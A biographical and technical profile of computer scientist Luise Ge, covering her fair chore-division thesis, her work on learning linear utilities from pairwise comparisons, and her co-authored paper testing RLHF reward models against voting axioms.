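# Luise Ge, computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis

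## From mathematics in Britain to a doctorate in St. Louis

Luise Ge is a doctoral student in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) who studies how computers can learn people's preferences and combine them into one decision. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly know Ge's name from citations of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which tests the scoring models used in AI training against standards from voting theory. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Ge's first position doesn't show who contributed most. Other researchers still use the paper's framework, "linear social choice", including Hollender and Kraiczy for most of their results in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Ge also continues to use it. *Optimized Distortion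 in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026), a conference paper written with two WashU colleagues, studies how much total satisfaction can be lost when a vote records only rankings.

Ge's CV, which is undated but includes papers from 2025, lists a first-class BSc in artificial intelligence and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh (2018 to 2022), an MSc in pure mathematics with distinction from Imperial College London (2022 to 2023), and a doctorate at WashU that Ge began in 2023 and expects to finish in 2028. Edinburgh's School of Informatics gave Ge two prizes in 2022, one for an outstanding honours project and one for the best final-year performance by a woman student. WashU awarded Ge a Cox Fellowship in 2023.

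According to Ge's homepage, last updated in November 2024, Ge came to Edinburgh to study cognitive science, wanting to find out how the mind works, and then turned to mathematics. Ge's student projects covered the stability of deep neural networks at Oxford in 2020, models of patients' daily routines in 2021, and cryptography built on category theory in 2022. The undergraduate thesis was more closely related to Ge's later work.

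### The chores thesis

In *Fair allocation*, Ge (2022) programmed and tested an algorithm by Simina Brânzei and Fedor Sandomirskiy for dividing unpleasant tasks. Kousha Etessami supervised the thesis, which is under the name Haijing Ge. Economists had studied the fair division of desirable things for decades but had paid much less attention to chores. Ge knew of no working program for this kind of chore division.

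This kind, called a competitive allocation, borrows its idea of fairness from markets. Each person puts a number on how unpleasant each chore is. Each chore has a price in points, which goes to whoever does it, and people can split a chore between them. Everyone must earn a fixed number of points. An allocation is competitive if all the chores get done and, at those prices, each person has the least unpleasant bundle of chores that earns the required points.

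Take two people, Ann and Ben, who must each earn 6 points from three chores.

| | Dishes | Laundry | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness for Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpleasantness for Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Balanced prices | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Lopsided prices | 6 | 4 | 2 |

At the balanced prices, dishes and laundry each give Ann a third of a unit of unpleasantness per point, and windows give her a full unit. So Ann does the dishes and half the laundry, earning 3 points from each. Ben does the windows and the other half of the laundry. Each bears 2 units of unpleasantness, compared with 3 if they had split every chore equally. Neither envies the other, since Ben's chores would give Ann 4 units.

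The lopsided prices also work. Ann earns all 6 points by doing the dishes, a burden of 1 for her, while Ben does the laundry and the windows, a burden of 3. Ben has no reason to swap, because the dishes would also be a burden of 3 for Ben. By symmetry, another outcome gives Ann the worse deal. The household therefore has three competitive outcomes, and the definition gives no reason to choose among them. When people divide desirable goods, the same rule fixes how well off everyone ends up, and computers can find the answer quickly. The solutions for chores are scattered, and an algorithm has to search for all of them.

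The algorithm has three phases. It first lists candidate patterns of which people do some of which chores. For two people, it sorts the chores by the ratio of one person's dislike to the other's and splits the list between them, with at most one chore shared at the split if the ratios all differ. With *m* chores, that leaves at most 2*m* − 1 patterns, or five for Ann and Ben. For larger groups, it combines the patterns of every pair of people. It then uses a formula to calculate how much unpleasantness each person would bear if a given pattern were right. Finally, it treats the points as a flow through a network, from people to chores, and checks whether that flow can use up every budget exactly. If it can, the flow also gives the shares and the prices.

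Ge wrote this in Python, replaced two of the suggested sub-algorithms with faster ones, and discarded duplicate patterns and those that left a person idle or a chore undone. These changes mattered less than a trick from the original paper, which swaps the roles of people and chores when there are fewer chores than people. For five people and four chores, this cuts the maximum number of combinations from 7¹⁰, about 282 million, to 9⁶, about 531,000. In Ge's tests, the running time fell from over an hour to seconds.

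With five people and five chores, swapping the roles of people and chores doesn't help. The maximum is 9¹⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, and Ge stopped the run after eight hours without an answer. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which running time grows only polynomially if either the number of people or the number of chores stays fixed. For three people and twenty chores, the method needs at most 39³ combinations, about 59,000, compared with some 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns. For five people and five chores, there are only 2²⁵ conceivable patterns, about 34 million, so the method can take more steps than checking every pattern.

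Ge also found that the scale on which people state their dislikes affects the running time, an effect the original paper had not considered. If people may answer only 1 or 2, the ratio between two people's answers can take just three values, and a pair never produces more than five patterns however many chores there are. However, people can then say less about what they mind. In the thesis, Ge answers the question of whether the method suits real life with "it depends", and warns against trying it with at least five people and at least five chores.

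Ge reports that up to 34 percent of trials in one setting had no competitive allocation, but this finding needs correcting. Existing theory guarantees at least one such allocation whenever everybody dislikes every chore at least a little, and a small case from the thesis can be checked by hand. Three people with dislikes (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1) divide two chores, and each must earn 1 point. The program returned no result. But at prices of 2 and 1, the first two people can each do half of the first chore and the third can do all of the second. Everyone then earns exactly 1 point, and nobody could earn it with less trouble. Because the program missed this solution, the "no solution" percentages are evidence about the program, not about chores. Ge also uses the same table to argue that a person can gain by lying about their dislikes, but the table omits an allocation with equal prices there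 too, so that argument is unproven. The limit at five still holds because it follows from the counting.

### Back to computer science

After Edinburgh, Ge spent a year studying geometry. Ge's master's thesis, titled "Introduction to toric varieties" in an earlier CV, dealt with shapes defined by polynomial equations whose properties mathematicians can work out from simple arrangements of cones. Paolo Cascini advised the thesis, and Ge says it was inspired by the "periodic table of shapes", a project to catalogue the basic building blocks of geometry.

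Ge gave reasons for leaving pure mathematics again in *Luise Ge*, a WashU student profile from early in the doctorate. Of many projects, Ge had most enjoyed those on fair allocation and algorithmic game theory (the study of rules for people with competing interests, and of how to compute their outcomes). The topic needed a lot of mathematics but had "a tighter connection to the world". Ge had always planned to do a PhD and hoped to become a professor. Ge described the research at that point as computational learning theory "with a taste of social choice theory". The interest in fair division came before the work on AI alignment, both by Ge's account and by the dates.

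On the homepage of November 2024, Ge also gives the "philosophical considerations and social impact" of computational problems as reasons for the return. Ge prefers to avoid the term "AI" "because of its overloaded interpretations" but doesn't elaborate, and the same page lists a paper with "AI Alignment" in its title. The complaint is about an ambiguous word and probably doesn't express a view of the technology.

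Ge lists two advisers on that homepage, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Brendan Juba, but the CV lists only Vorobeychik. A November 2026 copy of Juba's page lists Kris Nilsson as the only current doctoral student. Vorobeychik is therefore Ge's current adviser, and Juba is a co-author on two of the papers.

Vorobeychik uses game theory and optimization to build trustworthy AI, according to WashU's faculty page *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*. This work covers security and privacy, attacks on machine learning systems and incentive design, among other topics. Vorobeychik came to St. Louis from Vanderbilt University in 2018. Juba works on the theory of AI, starting from what algorithms can and cannot compute efficiently. WashU's faculty page *Brendan Juba* emphasizes algorithms that combine learning and reasoning, as common-sense reasoning requires. Juba earned a doctorate at MIT in 2010 and joined WashU in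 2014, after postdoctoral work at Harvard with Leslie Valiant.

### Comparisons, rewards and votes

In the chores thesis, people stated their dislikes as numbers. Ge's later work on preferences mostly starts from pairwise comparisons, which are easier to ask for because a person only has to pick the better of two options. AI developers collect these comparisons in large numbers. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at specifying it formally.

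In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

A reward model needs each response described as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The simplest reward is linear, which means it is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by a weight. Suppose the only two features are accuracy and brevity, and response A scores (3, 1) while response B scores (2, 2). For someone who gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, the reward is 7 for A and 6 for B. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of features, few of which can be named so simply.

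People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. The probability is 50 percent if the rewards are equal, about 73 percent if A's is higher by 1, and about 95 percent if it is higher by 3. In training, the choices are known, and the computer looks for the weights that make them as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))). With the weights above, a comparison that A wins adds 0.31, and one that B wins adds 1.31.

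If half the annotators have those weights and the other half have the reverse, 1 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, the second half prefer B by 6 to 5. Each response then wins half the time across the whole group, and the best single linear reward scores them equally, although no annotator is indifferent. The annotators disagree, but the Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, so fitting the model resolves it in a way nobody chose.

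Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to settle such disagreements by combining many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Researchers state axioms, which are properties a sensible method should have, and prove which methods satisfy them. A typical axiom requires that an option everyone prefers to another rank above it. Halpern and colleagues make the link to RLHF explicit. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders options by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. On this view, developers who fit a reward model are applying a voting rule, though few of them chose it deliberately.

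How much we can learn about people's preferences depends on how many comparisons each person makes. Alignment datasets usually drop the annotators' identities, which leaves about one bit of information per person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards are linear and that they can choose which comparisons to ask. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average reward, but not to tell how unequally that reward is spread. An option that half the people love and half hate can have the same average as one that everybody is indifferent to. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

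## Learning what people value from their comparisons

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, because an AI system can produce endless different responses and people see only a few of them. Voting theory, by contrast, usually assumes a fixed list of candidates. Ge's first paper as a doctoral student, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), is about when a set of comparisons holds enough information to generalize in this way, and how many comparisons a computer needs to learn one person's preferences. The paper's stated motivations include AI alignment, psychology, economics, game theory and computational social choice.

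In the paper's model, each option has *m* features with values between 0 and 1. The person's utility, the paper's word for reward, is a weighted sum of these features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. People sometimes answer wrongly because a random error distorts how good each option seems to them. The Bradley-Terry model uses one distribution for these errors, and the older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses another, the bell curve. Two options cannot differ by more than 1 in utility, so under standard Bradley-Terry noise people get even the clearest choice right only 73 percent of the time.

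The learner's goal can be prediction or recovery. Prediction means forecasting which of two new options the person prefers, when the new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones. Recovery means estimating the weights themselves. A passive learner takes whatever comparisons arrive, while an active learner chooses what to ask. The table shows when the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially.

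| | Answers without noise | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passive prediction | Always | If near-ties are rare |
| Passive recovery | Not for some data | If the data are varied and the noise has a suitable known form |
| Active prediction | Always | Under conditions on data and noise |
| Active recovery | Always | Under conditions on noise |

### Predicting answers

Without noise, the true weights agree with every answer, and the learner can use linear programming to find weights that agree with all the answers so far. Weights that mispredict more than a share ε of comparisons have a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of agreeing with the answers to *n* random comparisons, so enough data eliminates them. With *m* features and an accepted risk δ of drawing an unlucky sample, the number of comparisons needed is about (1/ε)(*m* + log(1/δ)), up to a constant. For ten features, 5 percent wrong predictions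 and a 1 percent risk, the formula gives about 290 comparisons.

Bradley-Terry noise removes this guarantee, because people choose almost at random between nearly equal options. If two options differ by 0.001 in utility, the person picks the better one 50.025 percent of the time. Identifying the better option by majority vote with 95 percent probability takes about 11 million answers, and halving the difference quadruples that number. If the typical difference halves with every added feature, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

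This negative result is less worrying for a system that only has to find good options. The paper's measure counts every wrong prediction equally, but confusing two nearly equal options does the person almost no harm.

Prediction becomes tractable again if near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues require data that aren't concentrated in a narrow band and that contain few extreme values. They also require an error rate that falls quickly enough as the difference in utility grows, as it does under Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller noise. These conditions ensure that the share of comparisons with an error rate within *t* of one half shrinks at least as fast as some power of *t*, so the learner can use an existing algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues.

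### Recovering the weights

A learner can predict a person's choices well without knowing how much weight the person gives each feature. In an example that isn't from the paper, a person judges responses only on accuracy and brevity, with a true weight of 0.7 on accuracy. If one response in every comparison is both more accurate and shorter, and there is no noise, the person always picks that response. Someone who cared only about accuracy or only about brevity would do the same. Even after a million such comparisons, the weight on accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, although the learner would predict further comparisons of this kind perfectly.

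Ge and colleagues use this kind of data to prove that passive recovery can fail even without noise. With such data, people with opposite weights can give identical answers, so no estimate can be close to both. A passive learner can recover the weights if its data happen to contain enough different trade-offs, but this isn't guaranteed.

Noise can help, because how often people make mistakes gives information about their weights. Suppose one response is better by 1 on accuracy and by 0.2 on brevity. For people who give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and brevity a weight of 0.3, its utility is higher by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so under the Bradley-Terry model they choose it 68.1 percent of the time. Someone who cared only about accuracy would choose it 73.1 percent of the time. A learner can calculate the weight of 0.7 from the 68.1 percent.

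The accuracy of the calculation depends on the noise model. If people's choices are twice as sensitive to differences in utility as the model assumes, the same 68.1 percent corresponds to a weight of 0.225 on accuracy. Ge and colleagues list the choice of noise model as an open question in the slides for a talk on the paper.

A positive result on recovery already existed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed the standard method of choosing the weights that make the observed answers most likely. They assumed a linear reward, known features of limited size and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights ŵ then satisfy

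‖ŵ − w\*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((*m* + log(1/δ))/*n*),

where w\* is the true weights, *n* is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The subscript Σ means that an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it would change the predicted differences between options in the data. If all the comparisons repeat one pair and there are three or more features, the bound can hold while most of the information about the weights is missing. For the weights to be accurate, the data must cover every direction in which the features can vary. Ge and colleagues extend the result from Bradley-Terry to a broader class of noise, but the extension requires the same coverage.

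Coverage matters in RLHF because training pushes a language model towards responses with high estimated rewards, and these can differ from the responses that annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons, there are cases with just four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. They propose lowering the estimated rewards of options that the data cover poorly. They see the penalty that RLHF developers use when a model drifts from its earlier behavior as a rough version of this.

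### Choosing the questions

An active learner can choose comparisons that test the trade-offs missing from the passive data. In the example with accuracy and brevity, it presents the person with response A, which is better on accuracy by 1 − *c*, and response B, which is better on brevity by *c*. Without noise, the person prefers A exactly when their weight on accuracy is above *c*.

The learner starts with *c* = 0.5. The person picks A, so the weight is between 0.5 and 1. The person then picks B at 0.75 and A at 0.625, so the weight is between 0.625 and 0.75. Each answer halves the range. After ten answers, the range is 1/1024 wide, from about 0.6992 to 0.7002.

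The algorithm in the paper does this one dimension at a time. Because the weights add up to one, *m* features leave *m* − 1 dimensions to search. The learner narrows the range in each to 2ε/√(*m* − 1), which confines the weights to a small box. Every point in the box is within ε of its center, so the center is a good enough estimate. This takes on the order of *m* log(√*m*/ε) questions. With six features and an error of 0.05, exact halving would take about 25 questions.

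Ge and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles active learning, since developers select pairs of responses before they collect answers. The resemblance is only partial, because the algorithm needs each answer before it can choose the next question. A fixed questionnaire would need 1,023 questions to match the ten above.

When answers are noisy, the learner asks each question many times and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear, the learner discards half the range. If the vote is close, the person must be nearly indifferent, so the weights are near the dividing line and the search in that dimension can stop. This method assumes the errors are independent, but a person who hears the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer.

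The number of repetitions depends on 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer at the edge of the desired precision. For Bradley-Terry noise, Ge and colleagues correctly conclude that the total is polynomial. They then simplify the bound to log(1/δ)/exp(ε/√*m*) and call it "much better" than the passive bound.

This simplification is wrong. It would mean that the number of answers needed hardly grows as the required precision increases, but *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ sets of weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p₀ − ½ is roughly ε/(4√(*m* − 1)), so the number of repetitions per question is proportional to 16(*m* − 1)/ε². For six features and an error of 0.05, this is 32,000 before further factors. Passive data with good coverage need about (*m* + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons in total, again up to a constant, so the corrected active bound is no better.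 The remaining advantage of choosing questions under noise is that the learner doesn't depend on the data happening to have good coverage.

Later research on RLHF supports this narrower claim. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) always picks the comparison that past answers reveal least about, and its guarantee does not depend on how well a passive dataset covers the options. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of answers needed in terms of the difficulty of the particular problem rather than the worst case.

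### What the model leaves out

The algorithm calculates the difference in features that a question should test, and someone then has to produce two real options with that difference. This is easy if the options are rows of numbers. But the features of a text usually come from inside a language model, and it is hard to write two sensible responses that differ in a prescribed way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their bounds cover the number of questions but not the computing needed to construct them. The 2026 paper on voters who answer one or two questions also assumes that suitable pairs exist for every direction, which Ge and colleagues describe there as a theoretical ceiling.

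The model also assumes that the learner is given the relevant features and whether more or less of each is better. Non-negative weights mean that more of a feature is never worse, so if some people like long answers and others like short ones, length and brevity have to be separate features. A linear utility also can't represent a preference for accuracy only up to a point, unless a feature already includes that cutoff. The model has a single set of weights, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

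*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for assuming linearity and tests the assumption. The reason is that the problem becomes intractable if utility can be any function that rises with every feature. Even finding the best option for two people with such utilities can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of features.

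For the test, 26 volunteers from academic communities compared possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. Each result consisted of six numbers, such as the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list and the average distance a heart travels, so the learner could make up any comparison. After about 40 questions on average, it had a set of weights for each person, and each volunteer then answered ten random questions as a check.

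The weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80 percent excluding those where people found the options too close to call. In most of the remaining misses, the model scored the rejected option higher by only 0.1 or less. Counting these predictions as correct raises the 80 percent to 93.6 percent.

The researchers also gave three language models the answers and written explanations of the 13 people who had supplied explanations. The best result was 79.2 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for the linear weights. That gap, about four answers in 130, is too small to show that the linear model is better, but the explanations evidently added little to what it had already captured.

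Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of *m* log(1/ε) questions, so Ge's count is close to the minimum. In their simulations with six features, Ge's algorithm needed about as few questions as their own method and fewer than the others they tried. But its accuracy suffered most when answers were noisy, and their method had 30 percent less error.

They apparently tested the version without repeated questions, since they allowed at most 250. That would explain the weakness, because a single wrong answer makes the search permanently discard the half that contains the true weight. They chose their own method for the volunteers partly for this reason.

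### Presentation history

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik's paper appeared in May 2024 at SCaLA 2024, a workshop on social choice and learning algorithms at the AAMAS conference in Auckland. The workshop posted papers online but published no formal proceedings. In October 2024, the paper was part of the preference theory session at ADT 2024, a conference on algorithmic decision theory at Rutgers University. Its title there had "Preference Queries" in place of "Comparison Queries". According to Ge's CV, the conference accepted it as a one-page abstract. It isn't among the full papers listed in dblp's *8th ADT 2024* or the three conference papers in ML Anthology's *Ge, Luise*, so the full paper seems to have remained a preprint.

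## Testing reward models against voting axioms, with Ariel Procaccia's group

Ge's paper with Juba is about learning one person's preferences. Around the same time, Ge was part of a larger group that studied what happens when one reward model has to combine the preferences of many people who disagree. Ge, Vorobeychik and Junlin Wu were at WashU, and Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira were at Harvard. The group worked on *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* from September 2023 to May 2024, starting at about the time Ge began the doctorate. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference that gives this distinction to a small share of accepted papers.

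Procaccia had already studied a version of the question in 2020, when he, Ritesh Noothigattu and Dominik Peters examined which voting axioms hold when a computer fits rewards to pairwise comparisons. They let every option have any reward, and found that Bradley-Terry fitting then respects unanimous preferences. The 2024 paper adds feature vectors and linear rewards, which Ge was also using in her work with Juba. The author list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show whether the axioms came from Harvard and the features from WashU.

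### Voters, candidates and two axioms

In the paper's model, each annotator is a voter and each response is a candidate with a known feature vector. Each voter has private weights and ranks the candidates by a linear reward, the weighted sum of their features. A voting rule combines the rankings into one, which must also be a ranking that some set of weights could produce. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes linear utilities as a standard assumption in theoretical work on RLHF.

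Requiring the final ranking to be linear rules out many outcomes. Suppose three responses differ only in length, at 100, 200 and 300 words. A linear reward can favor long responses or short ones, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the 200-word response first. Ordinary elections have no such restriction, but a reward model needs one to generalize to new responses.

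Ge and colleagues test rules against two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks *a* above *b*, the final ranking must put *a* above *b*. Every standard voting method satisfies this in ordinary elections.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority of voters on every pair, and some set of weights produces it, the rule must return that ranking. Some standard methods fail this, including the Borda count.

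The majority axiom often demands nothing, because majorities can go in a circle, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

### How fitting can overrule a unanimous vote

The main theorem covers methods that, like Bradley-Terry fitting, choose the weights that minimize a total penalty. Each comparison adds ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) to that total, where ℓ is the loss function. Such a method fails both axioms if ℓ meets two conditions. First, ℓ must be lower somewhere than it is at zero, so a tie isn't the best possible result. Second, ℓ must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Convex means that each equal increase in r(loser) − r(winner) adds at least as much penalty as the one before. The Bradley-Terry loss log(1 + eˣ) meets both conditions, as do the exponential and hinge losses, two common alternatives.

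A method fails an axiom if it violates it in even one possible case. Ge and colleagues construct such a case from three candidates and a near-copy of each. The originals are *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). The copies *a′* and *b′* are shifted by (−ε, 0), and *c′* by (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Two voters have weights (1, 4) and one has weights (−1, 0). The last column shows the rewards from Bradley-Terry fitting, which gives weights of about (0.42, 0.09).

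| Candidate | Features | Each majority voter | Minority voter | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| *a′* | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| *b′* | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| *c′* | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters prefer *c′* to *c*, but the fitted reward ranks *c* higher, which violates Pareto optimality. The method also violates majority consistency. The two majority voters share a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair and can be produced by some set of weights, but the method returns a different ranking.

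The reason is easiest to see when ε is close to zero and the fitted weights approach (0.47, 0). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69, so the votes pull the gaps between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *a* and *c* towards 0.69. But the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other two, so the best fit is 0.47, 0.47 and 0.94. Since *a* and *b* differ by one unit of the first feature, that feature gets a weight of 0.47. The two weights must also add up to 0.47, because *b* and *c* differ by one unit of both features, so the second weight is zero.

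The majority like *c′* because it has more of the second feature, and the minority like it because it has less of the first. The fitted reward favors the first feature and ignores the second, so it reflects neither group's reason. Each voter's own weights give a linear reward that respects the unanimous preference, but minimizing the loss doesn't produce one.

The printed proof mistakenly gives the majority voters weights of (1, 1). With those weights, *c′* would score −(1 − δ)ε and rank below *c*, so the vote would no longer be unanimous. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect weight vector in the proof and say it can be corrected, but don't print a replacement. With weights of (1, 2/δ), *c′* scores ε and the rest of the ranking stays as intended, so the theorem stands. When δ = 0.5, these weights are the (1, 4) in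 the table.

The violation is small. The fitted model predicts that *c′* would beat *c* 49 percent of the time, when the true figure is 100 percent. Halpern and colleagues point out that later training can magnify such errors. In the idealized version of RLHF, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses changes by a factor of e^(β × reward gap), where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. The probability of *c* relative to *c′* grows by a factor of about 1.5 when β is 10 and about 44 when β is 100.

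Near-copies are also common in practice, because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. But people are less likely to be unanimous about two nearly identical responses than about two very different ones. The theorem shows that fitting can override a consensus, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

### Why majority votes aren't enough

An obvious fix is to penalize the reward only for contradicting the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency for almost any nondecreasing loss function. It doesn't restore Pareto optimality, which no rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote can guarantee when the final ranking has to be linear.

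The proof uses five voters, four features and nine candidates. Eight candidates are extreme, with 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth is a compromise with 0.2 on every feature, and it beats each of the others by majority. No linear reward can put it first, because its reward is at most 0.8 times the size of the largest weight, while one of the extreme candidates has a reward equal to that size.

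The rule must therefore rank some extreme candidate above the compromise. For each such candidate, Ge and colleagues give five voters' rankings that produce the same majority results, but in which all five prefer the compromise to that candidate. A rule that depends only on majority results returns the same ranking for these voters, so it violates their unanimous preference.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

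A rule that satisfies both axioms therefore has to use the unanimous preferences as well as the majority results. Ge and colleagues construct one from the Copeland rule, which scores each candidate by how many others it beats in pairwise majority votes. They call their version leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each candidate's Copeland score and list every unanimous preference.
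2. Take the candidate with the highest score. Use linear programming to check whether any weights put it first while respecting all the unanimous preferences. If none do, try the candidate with the next-highest score, and continue until one passes.
3. Give first place to that candidate, then fill second place from the remaining candidates in the same way, keeping first place fixed.
4. Repeat for each lower place until no candidates remain.

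At least one ranking always passes, because every voter's own ranking is linear and respects the unanimous preferences. With *m* candidates, the procedure solves on the order of *m*² linear programs, which is manageable for a small set. In the six-candidate example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for *a* to 1 for *c′* and 0 for *c*. The weights (1, 4) produce that order, so the rule returns it, and *c′* ranks above *c*.

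The rule satisfies two further axioms. A candidate that more than half the voters rank first always wins, and a winner never loses first place because a voter moves it up. However, the rule can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of voters and a different one when the groups are combined. Ge and colleagues show that a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which minimizes the number of disagreements with voters, avoids this problem but violates Pareto optimality.

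The rule determines only the order of the rewards, which is a practical difficulty because RLHF also uses the gaps between them when it adjusts the language model. Many sets of weights can produce the same order with very different gaps, so someone using the rule would still need a principled way to choose the gaps.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods. Micha, who summarized the work for the 2025 AAAI conference, went further, writing that "it may be time to reconsider which algorithms are used" when preferences are diverse. The theorem alone is weak support for that, since it doesn't show how often the failures occur.

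The model also assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, whereas real annotators compare only a few pairs. This assumption makes the negative results stronger, because fitting fails even with complete information, but it is a limitation for the new rule. Developers could estimate majorities from a sample of voters, but no sample can confirm that everyone agrees. Ge later found that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, which helps in theory if developers can construct the right questions.

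### Richer rewards and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing linear rewards with a more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters.

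Their polynomial example needs only three voters, but for a polynomial of degree *k* it needs *k*(*k* + 1) + 2 candidates, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The result therefore allows a sufficiently flexible model to respect unanimity on any particular small dataset, but a model that flexible may not generalize well.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's prediction error into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish between responses, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from circular majorities, which no single reward can reproduce, and more detailed features can expose more of them. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

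In the example with six candidates, the twelve long comparisons between different groups determine the weights, and the short comparison between *c* and *c′* has almost no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons all have the same length and point evenly in all directions of the feature space, and some further assumptions hold. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions. Real responses are much less evenly spread, so the result doesn't give a ready-made solution, but it is a reason to experiment with selecting or reweighting comparisons.

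Their paper also gives unanimity a more practical meaning by treating written principles as the voters. Some developers use such principles, for example helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to judge responses. Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree, but one response can easily be better than another on all three principles, and a reward model that scores the better response lower is plainly wrong.

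### How often fitted rewards break the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence on frequency. They drop the assumption that every voter's ranking is linear. Without that assumption, the Copeland-based rule may find no acceptable candidate even for first place. They let each candidate's reward differ from the linear formula by its own correction, and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the example about length, a bonus for the 200-word response would let it come first.

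Such corrections exist only for candidates that people have already ranked, so they can't be used to score new responses. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues test the linear part of this version alone.

They used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question for public deliberation. For 500 questions, they counted how often a linear reward reversed majority preferences, including unanimous ones. The table compares Bradley-Terry fitting with their second method, first with all 768 features of each statement and then with smaller sets.

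| Features | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | All reversals, new method | Unanimous reversals, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous reversals, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report the first row as a 16.12 percent reduction, but it is a fall of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 percent of the reversals. With fewer features, most of the advantage disappears, and Bradley-Terry fitting overrides fewer unanimous preferences than the new method.

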